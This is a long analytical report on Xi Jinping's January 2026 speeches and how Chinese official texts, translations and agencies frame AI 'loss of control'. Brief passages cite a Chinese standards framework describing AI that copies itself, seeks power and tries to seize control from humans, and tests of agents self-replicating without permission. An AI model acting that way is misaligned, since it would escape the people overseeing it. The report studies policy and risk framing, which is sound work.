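# Xi Jinping's January 2026 warning about AI running out of control, and Chinese official thinking on AI safety

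## How do Xi's speeches reach the public, and who was he addressing in January 2026?

Xi Jinping leads China as general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, state president and chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. On 20 January 2026 he spoke in Beijing to the people who run the country's provinces, ministries and largest state companies. His subject was the economic plan for 2026 to 2030, but foreign media focused on his remarks about AI. The technology site Tom's Hardware, in *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), relayed a South China Morning Post story in which Xi called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation". Other outlets reported a warning that AI must not "spiral out of control".

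Establishing whether he said that, and what he meant by it, is harder than it would be for most heads of government. Xi gave the speech behind closed doors, and outsiders know it through written versions that state media released over the following 100 days. Neither the official summary nor the edited text contains either phrase. Chinese political terms also lose a good deal of their meaning in English translation.

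### The January seminar

Xi was speaking at a study seminar for provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School, the Party's academy for senior officials. The seminar ran from 20 to 23 January, according to *总书记开年第一课,干部群众这样学、这样干*, a feature by the official news agency Xinhua. Participants were there to study the decisions of the Central Committee's October 2025 meeting, which adopted the Party's recommendations for the fifteenth five-year plan.

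Xinhua's same-day summary, *习近平在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班开班式上发表重要讲话* (2026), lists who attended. All seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost leadership, were at the opening. The participants were the heads of every province-level region, of central Party and government departments, of centrally managed banks, companies and universities, and of army and armed police units. Leaders of the small non-Communist parties and of the national business federation sat in. Xinhua gave no headcount, but the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (文汇报) (2016) counted 186 participants at a seminar of the same type in January 2016, who spent four days studying Xi's speech on their own and holding group and plenary discussions.

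That 2016 seminar was held at the start of the thirteenth five-year plan. Xi opened another on 11 January 2021, at the start of the fourteenth, as Xinhuanet reported in *习近平在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的十九届五中全会精神专题研讨班开班式上发表重要讲话* (2021). So the planning calendar explains why the 2026 gathering was held, and AI was not an obvious reason for it. In *Xi wants top officials focused on manufacturing* (2026), published the day after the speech, the consultancy Trivium China described it as an annual address in which Xi explains the latest Central Committee meeting and the year's main issues. Trivium took manufacturing to be the message.

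Officials treat a speech like this as instruction, and Xi has been open about wanting them to. In *进一步全面深化改革中的几个重大理论和实践问题*, he told the October 2024 seminar that the leadership had convened it to unify thinking and action. Premier Li Qiang, who chaired the opening in 2026, told the audience to bring their thinking and actions into line with what Xi had just said.

His audience also had practical reasons to listen closely. Provinces and ministries were drafting their own five-year plans that winter, and Xi told them to fit those plans to the national one. In the edited text of the speech, *在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班上的讲话* (2026), he also rules out important posts for officials who avoid problems or shrink from risk.

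The speech then moved down the hierarchy. By 26 January Guangxi Medical University (广西医科大学) (2026) had put the summary into a study pack for its staff. In March the Party committee of the Fujian Drug Administration, a provincial regulator, did much the same in its *理论学习参考* (2026). A planning official in Shaanxi province told Xinhua that Xi's instructions on how to read the plan had given officials a method of study and a path to implementation. State media choose such quotations to flatter. The study packs are better evidence of the speech's reach, since neither body has much to do with industrial policy.

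### How a Politburo study session differs

On 30 January, ten days after the seminar opened, Xi spoke at a Politburo study session. At these regular sessions, the Politburo, made up of the Party's top two dozen or so officials, hears an outside expert lecture on a single topic and discusses it, and then Xi speaks. The topic that day was "future industries", and the lecturer was Yu Xiaohui, who heads a research academy under the industry ministry. The Washington think tank CSIS translated the official account as *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026).

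DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu on the uses of these meetings beyond education, which include signalling to lower officials, building consensus at the top and polishing leaders' images. The Politburo has devoted two sessions to AI, in October 2018 and April 2025.

A remark about technology therefore carries different weight in the two settings. In a study session, it is part of the day's subject, and staff have prepared it alongside an expert briefing. In the January seminar speech, it was one of dozens of topics, along with consumer demand, corruption and a shrinking population. But the seminar audience had to turn what it heard into local plans and budgets.

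### From closed room to print

Public speeches pose no such problem. When Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, People's Daily (人民日报) (2026), the Party's newspaper, printed the text the next day, including his greetings. A closed speech reaches the public in up to three stages.

Xinhua's readout comes out within hours or a day and summarizes the speech in the third person ("Xi pointed out", "Xi stressed"), with few direct quotations. Its wording is fixed. The version on the state television news, which the newsletter Sinocism translated in *Xi Jinping Delivered an Important Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2026), and the one in People's Daily (人民日报) of 21 January both match Xinhua's almost character for character. Officials study this text first, and for some speeches it may be the fullest account outsiders ever get. DigiChina's *Forum* described the Xinhua report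 on the 2025 AI session as the most extensive public account of Xi's remarks.

A sidelights report (*ceji*, 侧记) is a longer feature in which reporters describe the meeting and mix quotations from Xi with their own prose. It can include remarks that the readout omits, but it is not always clear which words are Xi's. Hunan Daily (湖南日报) (2026) carried a feature of this mixed type on 21 January. One sentence links Xi's instructions to a recent economic conference and is plainly the writers' own commentary. Another, also outside quotation marks, is an instruction to officials not to gulp the plan down like a date swallowed whole or settle for half-understanding it. Xinhua's readout has no such line, but in April both idioms appeared in the edited text as Xi's own words. The idioms are common, so this could be a coincidence, but more likely the writers had the speech or notes of it. Missing quotation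 marks are therefore weak evidence that a phrase came from the reporters. Words inside quotation marks are much safer to attribute to Xi, since editors in state media have strong reasons not to misquote the general secretary.

The last stage is publication in *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theoretical journal, which prints an edited text in the first person under Xi's name. It published the text of the 20 January speech on 30 April. The text of the 30 January speech, Xi's *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026), appeared about four months after he gave it.

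The readout leaves out blunt material that appears in the *Qiushi* text. In the version of the readout that CSIS translated, Xi tells officials to "guard against related risks". In *Qiushi* he names the risks as technology out of control, breaches of ethics and misuse of data, and asks for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The readout also omits his admission that China has quite a few weak points and his warning against local governments "burning money" on fashionable projects. Similarly, his complaints in the seminar speech about slapdash local plans and officials who win promotion by inventing statistics appear only in *Qiushi*.

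Speeches can also lose material before *Qiushi* publishes them. In Xinhua's readout of the seminar speech, Xi cites the international situation and the new technological revolution as examples of factors to watch. The two examples he develops in the April *Qiushi* text are technology, with AI first, and population decline.

The *Qiushi* text is probably the most authoritative of the three, because it is the only one Xi signs. The readout comes next, since it is official and widely copied, though it paraphrases him. A sidelights report ranks below both, except for its direct quotations. This ranking is based on the form of the documents and how officials use them, and there may well be exceptions.

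The *Qiushi* text is an edited version of the speech, not a transcript. Editors had months to work on it, so it reflects what the leadership wanted in print in April or May as well as what Xi said in January. It may omit phrases Xi spoke, and editors could have added "technology out of control" to the 30 January speech in the spring. More likely, Xinhua cut the phrase from its readout, which also shortens nearly everything around that passage.

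### Three words that translate badly

*Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". When the Politburo studied disaster relief in April 2026, Xi presented protection from natural disasters as part of high-level *anquan*, according to the official account reproduced by an architecture college (建筑学院, 2026). In *guojia anquan*, "national security", the word also covers espionage and political stability. English translators have to choose one meaning. DigiChina rendered Xi's 2018 standard for AI as "secure, reliable, and controllable", but "safe" would have been just as correct. The choice matters because English-speaking specialists use "AI safety" mostly for accidents and systems that behave in unintended ways, and "AI security" mostly for attackers and rival states. A Chinese drafter doesn't have to choose, and the context often doesn't show which sense is meant.

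*Kekong* (可控) means "controllable", but the word doesn't specify what must be controlled or by whom. In the 2018 phrase it describes AI itself. At the April 2025 session Xi called for AI hardware and software that are *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "self-reliant and controllable", according to the readout posted by the Zhejiang transport department, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*. The worry there is dependence on foreign suppliers of advanced chips and basic software. By July 2026, "secure and controllable" appeared next to a call to keep AI "always under human control", which is a different concern, in the English account that Botswana's Daily News ran as *Xi offers four observations on AI development governanance* (2026). Counting how often Chinese leaders say "controllable" is therefore a poor measure of their worry about runaway machines, because many of the uses are about chip policy.

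*Shikong* (失控) joins the characters for "lose" and "control". Chinese writers can leave out who loses control and of what, so the word can describe a runaway truck, a market, a crowd or a computer program. English translations add different connotations. "Loss of control" is close to a technical term in AI research, where it means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down a system. "Spiral out of control" suggests a process that feeds on itself and gets worse, and could equally describe prices or a protest. In the *Qiushi* text of 30 January, the phrase is *jishu shikong* (技术失控), "technology out of control", and Xi applies it to future industries in general, including fusion power, quantum technology and robots.

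### Coordinating development and security

Both January speeches use the set phrase *tongchou fazhan he anquan* (统筹发展和安全), "coordinate development and security". CSIS translates the verb as "balance", which is readable but suggests that more of one means less of the other. *Tongchou* is a planning term for arranging things as a whole. Under this formula, officials must plan growth and protection against danger together, instead of pursuing growth first and dealing with the damage later.

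In July 2026, after Xi had compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, state television's website (央视网, CCTV) explained the comparison for a general audience in *联播+丨面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026). It said that running fast means development, running steadily means security, and neither may be neglected. In the commentary, markets and government incentives supply the speed, while laws, policies and ethical codes are the reins.

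The formula leaves open whether development or security takes priority when they conflict. In the *Qiushi* text of the seminar speech, Xi calls security the precondition of development, a sentence missing from the readout, and ties it to his wider national security doctrine. Elsewhere he emphasizes growth. The formula is also so common, applied to earthquakes as well as algorithms, that finding it in a speech reveals very little. The words around it are more useful. On 20 January Xi followed it with national security and social stability, and on 30 January with ways of regulating new technology without stifling it.

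### The bodies that carry the words out

Six organisations do most of the official work on AI risk:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content, data and AI services offered to the public. It is a Party office and a state agency at once, so the news site Enorth (北方网), in *习近平向2024世界智能产业博览会致贺信* (2024), gave one of its deputy heads two titles.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs industrial policy, and it led more than 120 institutes and companies in writing the 2026 standards system for humanoid robots, as Wang and Zhang (王 and 张) (2026) reported.
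- The Ministry of Science and Technology steers state research, and according to Fudan University it has supported Shanghai in building a national pilot zone for AI.
- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs negotiates with other governments and presents China's positions on AI abroad.
- The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service, and it also publishes warnings to ordinary citizens about risks from technology.
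- TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes the technical documents that spell out what a general demand for "safe" or "controllable" AI requires of a company.

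## What did Xi say about AI in January 2026, and was the warning his?

Citing state media, The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026) reported that Xi had told officials China must not let AI "spiral out of control". The story, by Meaghan Tobin and Xinyun Wu, came out on 2 February, and The Star in Malaysia ran it three days later under the same title.

A feature about the January seminar by Xinhua, the state news agency, contains Chinese wording close to this, but the reporters wrote it in their own voice and did not attribute it to Xi. It comes directly after a quotation in which Xi calls AI an epoch-making change. Xi did speak of "technology out of control" that month, but in a different speech on another subject, and that passage was not public until the end of May.

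| Published | Text | Wording | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Xinhua's readout of the seminar speech | "New round of technological revolution"; AI not named | Xi, in paraphrase |
| 24 January | Xinhua's sidelights report | AI as an "epoch-making major technological change" after steam, electricity and the internet | Xi, in quotation marks |
| 24 January | The next two sentences of the same report | Misapplied, AI and similar technologies may even bring a risk of "technology out of control"; act early and carefully | Nobody named |
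| 31 January | Readout of the Politburo session, in the CSIS translation | "Guard against related risks" | Xi, in paraphrase |
| 2 February | The New York Times, and on 5 February The Star | China must not let AI "spiral out of control" | Xi, "according to state media" |
| 30 April | Xi's seminar speech in *Qiushi* | AI brings "some latent dangers" | Xi, edited |
| End of May | Xi's Politburo speech in *Qiushi* | "Technology out of control", breaches of ethics, misuse of data | Xi, edited |

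### Sixty characters in a Xinhua feature

The readout of 20 January gives no clear sign that AI came up. The ordinary Chinese term for it, *rengong zhineng* (人工智能), does not appear. In Xinhua's summary, Xi tells industries to become more "intelligent", a planning term that covers factory automation as well as AI. The references to risk are general: China faces risks and challenges alongside its opportunities, and officials are to coordinate development and security and be good at confronting risks. Based on this text alone, Trivium had good reason to treat manufacturing as the message.

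Remarks about AI at the seminar became public on 24 January, the day after it closed, when Xinhua published its sidelights report. The report is long and includes descriptions of the Party School in snow and admiring comments from unnamed participants. Midway through, the reporters discuss four pairs of considerations that they say came up often at the seminar: new and old industries, domestic and foreign markets, development and security, and the economy and society. They put AI under development and security.

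Xi's words come first, in quotation marks. He says that frontier technologies such as AI, quantum technology and biotechnology are emerging together, and that AI attracts the most attention. The quotation ends with him saying that people regard AI as another "epoch-making major technological change" (划时代的重大技术变革) after the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

The next two sentences are the reporters' own words. They write that if people apply AI and other frontier technologies improperly, this will cause security problems such as false information and data theft, and may even create a risk of technology running out of control (*jishu shikong*, 技术失控). They call for catching problems early and while they are small, anticipating and preventing them, and handling the matter with care.

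The feature then turns to national security in general. It quotes Xi directly again, recalling that security was his main subject at the first seminar of this kind after the 2012 Party congress. A quotation from 2013 follows, on how unforeseeable dangers multiply as the country advances. The warning therefore sits between two passages in which the reporters carefully marked Xi's words as his.

The Chinese sentence is also milder than its English version. It presents the dangers as the result of people using the technologies improperly, and it lists loss of control last, after the word "even". It also covers quantum technology and biotechnology as well as AI.

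Xinhua also gave the warning little attention. A companion feature issued the same day quoted a dozen officials, company managers and academics on what the speech meant for their work. None of them mentioned AI; they talked about medical scanners, coal mines, ski resorts and health insurance.

### From Xinhua's reporters to Xi

Tobin and Wu almost certainly took the warning from the sidelights report. They follow the order of the Xinhua passage: the epoch-making change, then the steam engine, electricity and the internet, then loss of control, then early action, anticipation, prevention and caution. The second January speech can't have been their source, because its readout lacks the phrase and *Qiushi* did not print the full text for another four months.

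The New York Times account differs from Xinhua's Chinese text in several ways. The biggest difference is that the Times attributed the warning to Xi, when it was written by Xinhua's reporters. They described a possible consequence of misuse, but the Times wrote that China "must not let" this happen. The Times also mentioned only AI, where the Chinese text referred to AI and other frontier technologies, and it added the word "decisively" to the advice to act early. The newspaper corrected the story on the day it appeared, but the correction changed only the city where a lawyer works.

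Attributing the warning to Xi may be a mistake, but it is an understandable one. The Xinhua passage opens with what Xi said about AI at the opening ceremony, and the text after the closing quotation mark is still part of a passage about his views on AI. "According to state media" accurately described where the warning came from, but it would have been safer to write that Xinhua had issued the warning in an article about Xi's speech.

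Other foreign reports used only the part in quotation marks. Tom's Hardware, relaying the South China Morning Post, quoted the "epoch-making technological transformation" and a warning about rushing into new industries, but did not mention loss of control. Both quotations appear in the sidelights report but not in the readout of 20 January, so the Post was probably working from the same Xinhua feature. Tom's Hardware also reports that Xi urged a "whole-of-nation" approach to bottlenecks, a phrase with no clear match in any of the Chinese versions of the speech. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI* (2026) opens with summary points on the comparison with the early internet, progress in software and the shortage of advanced chips.

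Specialists who follow Chinese policy were more cautious. Trivium China (2026) reported within two days of the feature that Xinhua had disclosed a discussion of AI's security risks at the seminar. Its headline attributed the discussion to "senior officials" and did not name Xi. In July, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that Xi's speech in Shanghai that month was his "first known mention" of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. The January alarm she cited was the one at the Politburo session, about future technologies in general. Her account implies that the warning in the sidelights report was not Xi's.

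None of the official texts of the seminar speech credits him with it either.

### What *Qiushi* cut

The text that *Qiushi* published on 30 April mentions AI by name once. In it, Xi says that a technological revolution with AI as its leading example is producing new ways of working, learning and living. He says it has helped development in many respects but has also brought "some latent dangers" (潜在隐患), so officials must both use the opportunity and strengthen governance to avoid risk. This version doesn't mention an epoch-making change or a loss of control.

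"Latent dangers" is a mild phrase. Later in the speech, Xi uses the same noun, *yinhuan* (隐患), for the problems that officials' vanity projects leave behind. Someone who read only the *Qiushi* text would conclude little more than that Xi thinks AI has some downsides that need managing.

But the editors cut a good deal from this speech, including lines that Xi certainly spoke. For example, *Qiushi* dropped the epoch-making sentence, which Xinhua printed in quotation marks. Xi evidently liked the comparison, because *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026) goes through the same three inventions again before turning to AI.

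The April text in *Qiushi* also omits or condenses several other quotations from the sidelights report. Xi told the seminar that he had heard many foreign politicians praise China's five-year plans on diplomatic occasions, but *Qiushi* has only an impersonal remark about wide international acclaim. He described officials who loudly support central decisions and then carry them out selectively, and others who prefer putting on a show to getting things done. *Qiushi* reduces this to a short list of bad habits. It omits his recollection that he concentrated on security at the first seminar after the 2012 congress. So the absence of a phrase from the April text is poor evidence that Xi never said it.

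Where the two texts overlap, the sidelights report closely matches *Qiushi*. Both contain, word for word, Xi's line that economic and social development must not be like one long leg and one short leg, and his explanation of why modern industry comes first among the plan's tasks. One sentence on officials' performance differs only in that *Qiushi* reverses the two halves of a phrase meaning "hard, practical work". The reporters clearly had the speech, a recording or very good notes.

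This makes a further check possible, because these reporters, like those of Hunan Daily, did not always put Xi's words in quotation marks. At one point they write, with no quotation marks, that innovation is advancing by leaps, that society is changing broadly and deeply and that new things keep appearing. In *Qiushi* that sentence is Xi's, character for character. Elsewhere they remark that officials should learn from successful experiments and from the wisdom of the masses, again without quotation marks, and it turns out to be Xi's sentence with a couple of words changed. A third case, on officials' idea of achievement as a "fundamental" question, is closer to boilerplate but also matches exactly. None of the three sentences is in the readout, so the reporters must have had them from the speech itself. (The alternative is that *Qiushi*'s editors copied reporters' prose into a text signed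 by the general secretary, which is hard to believe.)

So the two sentences on loss of control may well be Xi's too, shortened or lightly reworded. The structure of the *Qiushi* passage fits this: like the sidelights passage, it moves from AI's importance to its dangers and then to the need for careful governance. At a minimum, Xi followed his praise of AI with some kind of caution, but we don't know how specific he was.

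There are reasons to doubt that Xi went as far as the reporters did. They quote him on AI but close the quotation marks before the warning. If the warning had been his next sentence, the easiest course would have been to keep quoting him, and a warning from Xi about technology out of control is bigger news than one from Xinhua. Much of the feature's unquoted prose is also plainly the reporters' own, including the weather, a paragraph of growth statistics and a classical maxim about planning for ten thousand generations. The reporters introduce the four pairs of considerations as things that people kept raising at the seminar, so the two sentences could be a summary of the group discussions. They could also have taken the wording from official documents, which had warned of loss of control before 2026.

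Political sensitivity is a weak explanation for the phrase's absence from *Qiushi*, because the journal printed it a month later in another of Xi's speeches. If he did say it on 20 January, the editors probably cut it when they condensed his whole discussion of AI into a single sentence, which removed the praise as well as the warning.

It is somewhat more likely than not that Xi said something on 20 January close to what the reporters wrote. The odds that he used the words "out of control" are closer to even. Either way, the warning carries some official weight because Xinhua published it in a feature built around his speech, but it carries much less than a quotation from Xi would.

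### The phrase in Xi's own name

The second January speech raises the opposite problem. Here the words are Xi's, and the doubt is about whether he was talking about AI.

Xi warned about AI running out of control at the Politburo study session of 30 January on future industries, but the first reports did not include the phrase. The official English version, Xinhua's *Xi urges breakthroughs in development of industries of the future* (2026), is as vague as the Chinese readout, using the words "prevent related risks". CSIS listed the main points as industrial development, the leading role of companies and the need for patient policy support.

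On 2 February, Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026) covered the session without mentioning a warning. It focused on how the state would support new sectors. Trivium also calculated that the current Politburo had devoted about a quarter of its study sessions to technology, up from around 15% between 2018 and 2023. This coverage fairly reflected what Xinhua had released.

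The list of risks that begins with "technology out of control" became public only when *Qiushi* printed the speech in its eleventh issue of the year. Unlike the earlier coverage, this text doesn't mix reporters' words with Xi's.

The list comes in the speech's fifth and last point, on governance. Xi has just asked ministries and local governments to stop working at cross purposes, and he goes on to say the aim is to let new industries live while managing them well. After a line on international standards and rules, he turns to officials' ignorance of science and compares leaders who don't follow technological change to the blind men feeling an elephant.

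As for which technologies might get out of control, Xi names six fields as the main directions for the next five years:

- quantum technology
- biomanufacturing
- hydrogen and fusion energy
- brain-computer interfaces
- embodied AI
- sixth-generation mobile networks

Embodied AI, which acts through a physical body such as a robot, is the only kind of AI on the list, which omits general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. The ordinary Chinese term for AI does not appear in the speech. Embodied AI is covered by a separate term, *jushen zhineng* (具身智能), or "embodied intelligence".

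AI is surely one of the things that Xi and his drafters had in mind. A warning about technology out of control could apply to robots, and misuse of data also suggests AI, although it fits brain-computer interfaces just as well. But an engineered microbe that escapes from a factory would also be technology out of control. In DigiChina, Arcesati accurately describes Xi as speaking of future technologies "writ large".

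None of the January texts that carry Xi's name connects AI with technology getting out of control. In the seminar speech, he discusses AI and mentions latent dangers. In the Politburo speech, he warns of technology getting out of control but does not discuss AI as such. In state media that month, only two unattributed sentences in the sidelights report connect the two.

The Politburo speech bears on who wrote those sentences. The reporters listed false information, data theft and technology out of control. Six days after their feature appeared, Xi listed technology out of control, breaches of ethics and misuse of data. Both lists mention data, and both use the same four characters for "technology out of control". Xinhua's reporters could not have copied the speech, because Xi had not yet given it. Perhaps both drew on stock language circulating in Beijing that winter, or perhaps Xi's staff,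 who would have been preparing the two speeches within weeks of each other, used the same list in both. The second possibility makes it a little more likely that the seminar warning was Xi's, though the overlap would be stronger evidence if the phrase were rarer.

### A separate complaint about reckless investment

Foreign coverage of the seminar also reported that Xi warned officials not to rush blindly into new technology. This warning is certainly his, since the sidelights report quotes it and *Qiushi* prints it, but it is not about machines or technologies escaping control.

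Tom's Hardware presented it as a message to provincial governments that AI must not become an unchecked spending race, and linked it to China's surplus of idle data centres. That is a reasonable guess about one of Xi's worries. In the Chinese, however, he is talking about "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for growth driven by advanced technology of every kind. He says officials must not all rush in at once or follow fashion, and above all must not abandon the strengths of traditional industry out of love for the new. According to the sidelights report, he then added that by "old" he did not mean backward, and that backward industries should go, but *Qiushi* cut this explanation.

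Xi had been making this complaint for some time. According to the sidelights report, he told legislators from Jiangsu province in March 2024 to avoid headlong rushes, bubbles and a single model for every place. In January 2025 he told officials in the north-eastern province of Liaoning not to write off traditional industries as low-end and shut them down, because the old sources of growth might fail before new ones were ready. At the 2026 seminar he extended the argument to infrastructure. In the *Qiushi* text, he asks planners to work out what a project will cost and return, and not to build so far ahead of demand that the money is wasted.

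Xinhua's Chinese text separates two concerns that the loose English phrase "spiral out of control" makes easy to confuse. Its reporters write specifically of *technology* out of control, which they list with false information and data theft. They discuss the investment problem elsewhere in the feature, under new and old industries.

Xi also treats wasteful investment and loss of control as separate problems. In the first of the Politburo speech's five points, on planning, he attacks local governments that follow trends and "burn money". He wants each region to develop what suits it and officials to adopt a sounder idea of what counts as achievement. He raises loss of control in the fifth point, and to deal with it he asks for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

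## What does "loss of control" mean in Chinese official language, and was it new?

Xi had already asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in April 2025, when he was talking about AI. The phrase "loss of control" was also already in Chinese official use. In September 2024 TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published a list of AI risks that ended with machines trying to seize control from humans. Xi himself seems to have first used the phrase about technology in January 2026.

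Officials use *shikong* and related words for several different worries, however, and only some of these involve a machine that disobeys.

### Four things that can get out of control

Specialists in Beijing have no agreed definition of *shikong* ("loss of control"). Li Qiang, a scholar of military law (not the premier), wrote the entry on the term in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published three weeks before the January seminar. He says the word has no established meaning in Chinese writing on AI. Working from the ordinary meaning of "control", he proposes that an AI system is out of control if it does not run toward the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and step in. This is one scholar's proposal, but it draws on official documents, which use the word in more than one way.

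In its most dramatic sense, "loss of control" refers to a system that escapes human command. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) describes AI that gathers outside resources for itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from people. The framework also uses the term in a more ordinary sense. In a passage on AI in finance, energy, transport and medicine, it lists "loss of control caused by improper use or external attacks" alongside poor performance and outages. Its examples are self-driving and automated diagnosis, where a failure can injure people or cost them money.

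Officials also use *shikong* for misuse that the state can't contain, even when the AI does exactly what its user asks. Version 2.0 of the Framework, from September 2025, has an entry on loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It says that training data include the basic theory behind such weapons, and that extremists might learn to design and make them with the help of tools that let a model look up outside documents. Existing controls would then stop working.

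For investment and competition, the usual word is "disorderly". Version 2.0 criticises "disorderly construction of computing infrastructure" that uses up electricity, land and water, according to Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025) in China Daily. Chinese leaders have made a similar complaint about rivalry between countries. One of China's top seven officials warned the World Economic Forum in Davos of unrestrained AI competition, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation with an office in Beijing. Later in 2025 Li Yan, who directs technology research at a leading national security think tank, warned in an interview that strategic misjudgements could grow into a confrontation nobody could control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* lists this separately from her other fear, that people would lose control of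 self-learning AI.

Chinese officials use different terms again for information that the Party cannot manage. In 2024 TC260 warned that AI-generated content could threaten "ideological security" and that social media bots could gain the power to set the agenda online. Its drafters also worried that AI would upset the social order and traditional views on employment, fertility and education. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Sheehan and Singer (2025) argue that control over politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules. They connect this with the fear of AI escaping human control, since such a system would also be outside the Party's control.

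In the January texts, Xinhua's reporters treated false information and reckless investment as separate problems, so by "loss of control" they probably meant neither information nor disorder. The remaining meanings are misuse and systems that escape or malfunction. The reporters' sentence begins with people applying AI improperly, which is close to TC260's 2024 line about improper use. An official could easily have read it as a warning about careless or abusive deployment, without thinking of machines seizing power.

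Xi's list at the Politburo session doesn't give a cause for technology getting out of control. The phrase could cover an escaped AI system, a malfunction or weapons knowledge in the wrong hands.

### What Xi and the Party said about AI risk from 2014

In 2014 Xi told a conference of China's national academies of science and engineering that some AI robots already had a considerable capacity for independent thought and learning. China News Service quoted the remark in July 2026, along with his comments that there were many such new fields and that China should assess the situation, plan quickly and push ahead. He mentions no danger in the quoted lines, and seems to have been urging scientists not to miss an opportunity.

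Xi mentioned risk at the Politburo's first session on AI, in October 2018. He asked for more work on analysing and preventing "potential risks in the development of AI", and he wanted AI to be "secure, reliable, and controllable", according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018). These remarks take up one sentence near the end of a long readout mostly about growth. In the same paragraph he called for more AI in public security and better prediction of what the public needs. He also named "autonomous operation" as one of the technology's new characteristics, with no sign of alarm.

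At its 2024 plenum, the Central Committee issued a broad decision on reform that called for the Party to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety", in the translation that Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI quote in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*. The line made supervision of AI part of the national reform programme, but it does not identify the danger.

Xi went into more detail at the second Politburo session on AI, in April 2025. He said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunity, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He called for faster work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical criteria, and for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also repeated the 2018 standard that AI must be safe,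 reliable and controllable.

Specialists disagreed about how much had changed. In DigiChina, Scott Singer called this Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns up to then and expected regulation to follow soon. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little the message had changed despite the technology's advances since 2018. The readout doesn't mention language models, agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). Toner also noted that the Politburo's lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an older-style researcher who specialised in computer vision.

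Wagner and Zhou took a position between the two. They pointed out that the leadership had never called AI risks "unprecedented" before and that a full paragraph on safety was unusual in a document of this kind. But Xi had named no specific technology or scenario, and they thought he was giving existing policy more emphasis without changing its direction. This reading fits the texts best. Toner's point about the lecturer now looks weaker, because Zheng later warned of loss of control through AI that repeatedly improves itself, as Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* reported. It isn't known whether he told the Politburo this in April.

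Neither the 2018 nor the 2025 readout mentions AI getting out of control. But the readout of Xi's 30 January 2026 speech also omits the phrase, so he may have used it in April 2025 too, even though that readout leaves it out.

### Monitoring, early warning and emergency response

According to Wagner and Zhou, only the wording of the April 2025 request was new. They found similar mechanisms in China's 2021 ethics guidelines for AI and in the February 2025 revision of the national emergency response plan. At the Politburo session on future industries in January 2026, Xi asked for the same three things in the same order, but for new technologies in general.

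By then TC260 had turned the phrase into a procedure. In September 2025 it published guidelines for AI emergencies, which Concordia AI summarised. They cover three types of incident:

- harmful or illegal content, which includes a model that shares hacking techniques
- leaks, tampering and other data problems
- cyberattacks on AI systems

TC260 grades incidents on four levels by the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Its example of the most serious level is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Companies are to set up response teams and run drills. They should monitor a model's inputs, outputs and parameters in real time, with automatic alerts. When something goes wrong, they can suspend the service or retrain the model, and they must report significant incidents to the regulator.

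Concordia AI found that the guidelines closely resemble China's existing rules for handling cybersecurity incidents and never mention loss of control. In late 2025, then, official instructions on "monitoring, early warning and emergency response" for AI covered illegal content, leaks and hacking. When Xi applied the phrase to "technology out of control" a few months later, he was reusing a general remedy from emergency management, in which the state expects accidents and prepares to catch them early. The remedy doesn't imply slowing the technology down.

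The documents for the new five-year plan are less specific about danger. According to *网络安全 2026* (2026), a Chinese report on cybersecurity, the main theme of security policy in the Central Committee's October 2025 proposals is preventing and defusing risks of all kinds and making the economy and society more resilient over the next five years. The report's summary presents AI as a technology that can strengthen security. On AI governance, the proposals call for better laws, policies, application rules and ethical guidelines, the same measures Xi listed in April.

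Premier Li Qiang repeated the list on 11 February 2026, at a State Council study session on AI. Xinhua's English account, *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026), does not report him mentioning monitoring, early warning or emergency response. Most of his points concerned innovation, commercial use and the supply of data, computing power and electricity. Zhou Bowen, head of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, briefed him. The laboratory's researchers had published tests of whether AI agents copy themselves without permission.

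China News Service counts the 2026–2030 five-year plan, which the national legislature approved in March 2026, as the third in a row to mention AI. The agency presents this as a sign of Xi's foresight about an important industry. The mentions are not evidence that officials were worried about AI running out of control.

The agency also quotes Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai, where he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures for "preventing loss of control" (防范失控).

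| Phrase | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Safe (or secure), reliable and controllable | Politburo, October 2018; Politburo, April 2025; Framework 2.0, September 2025 |
| Laws, policies, application rules and ethical guidelines | Politburo, April 2025; plan proposals, October 2025; Li Qiang, February 2026 |
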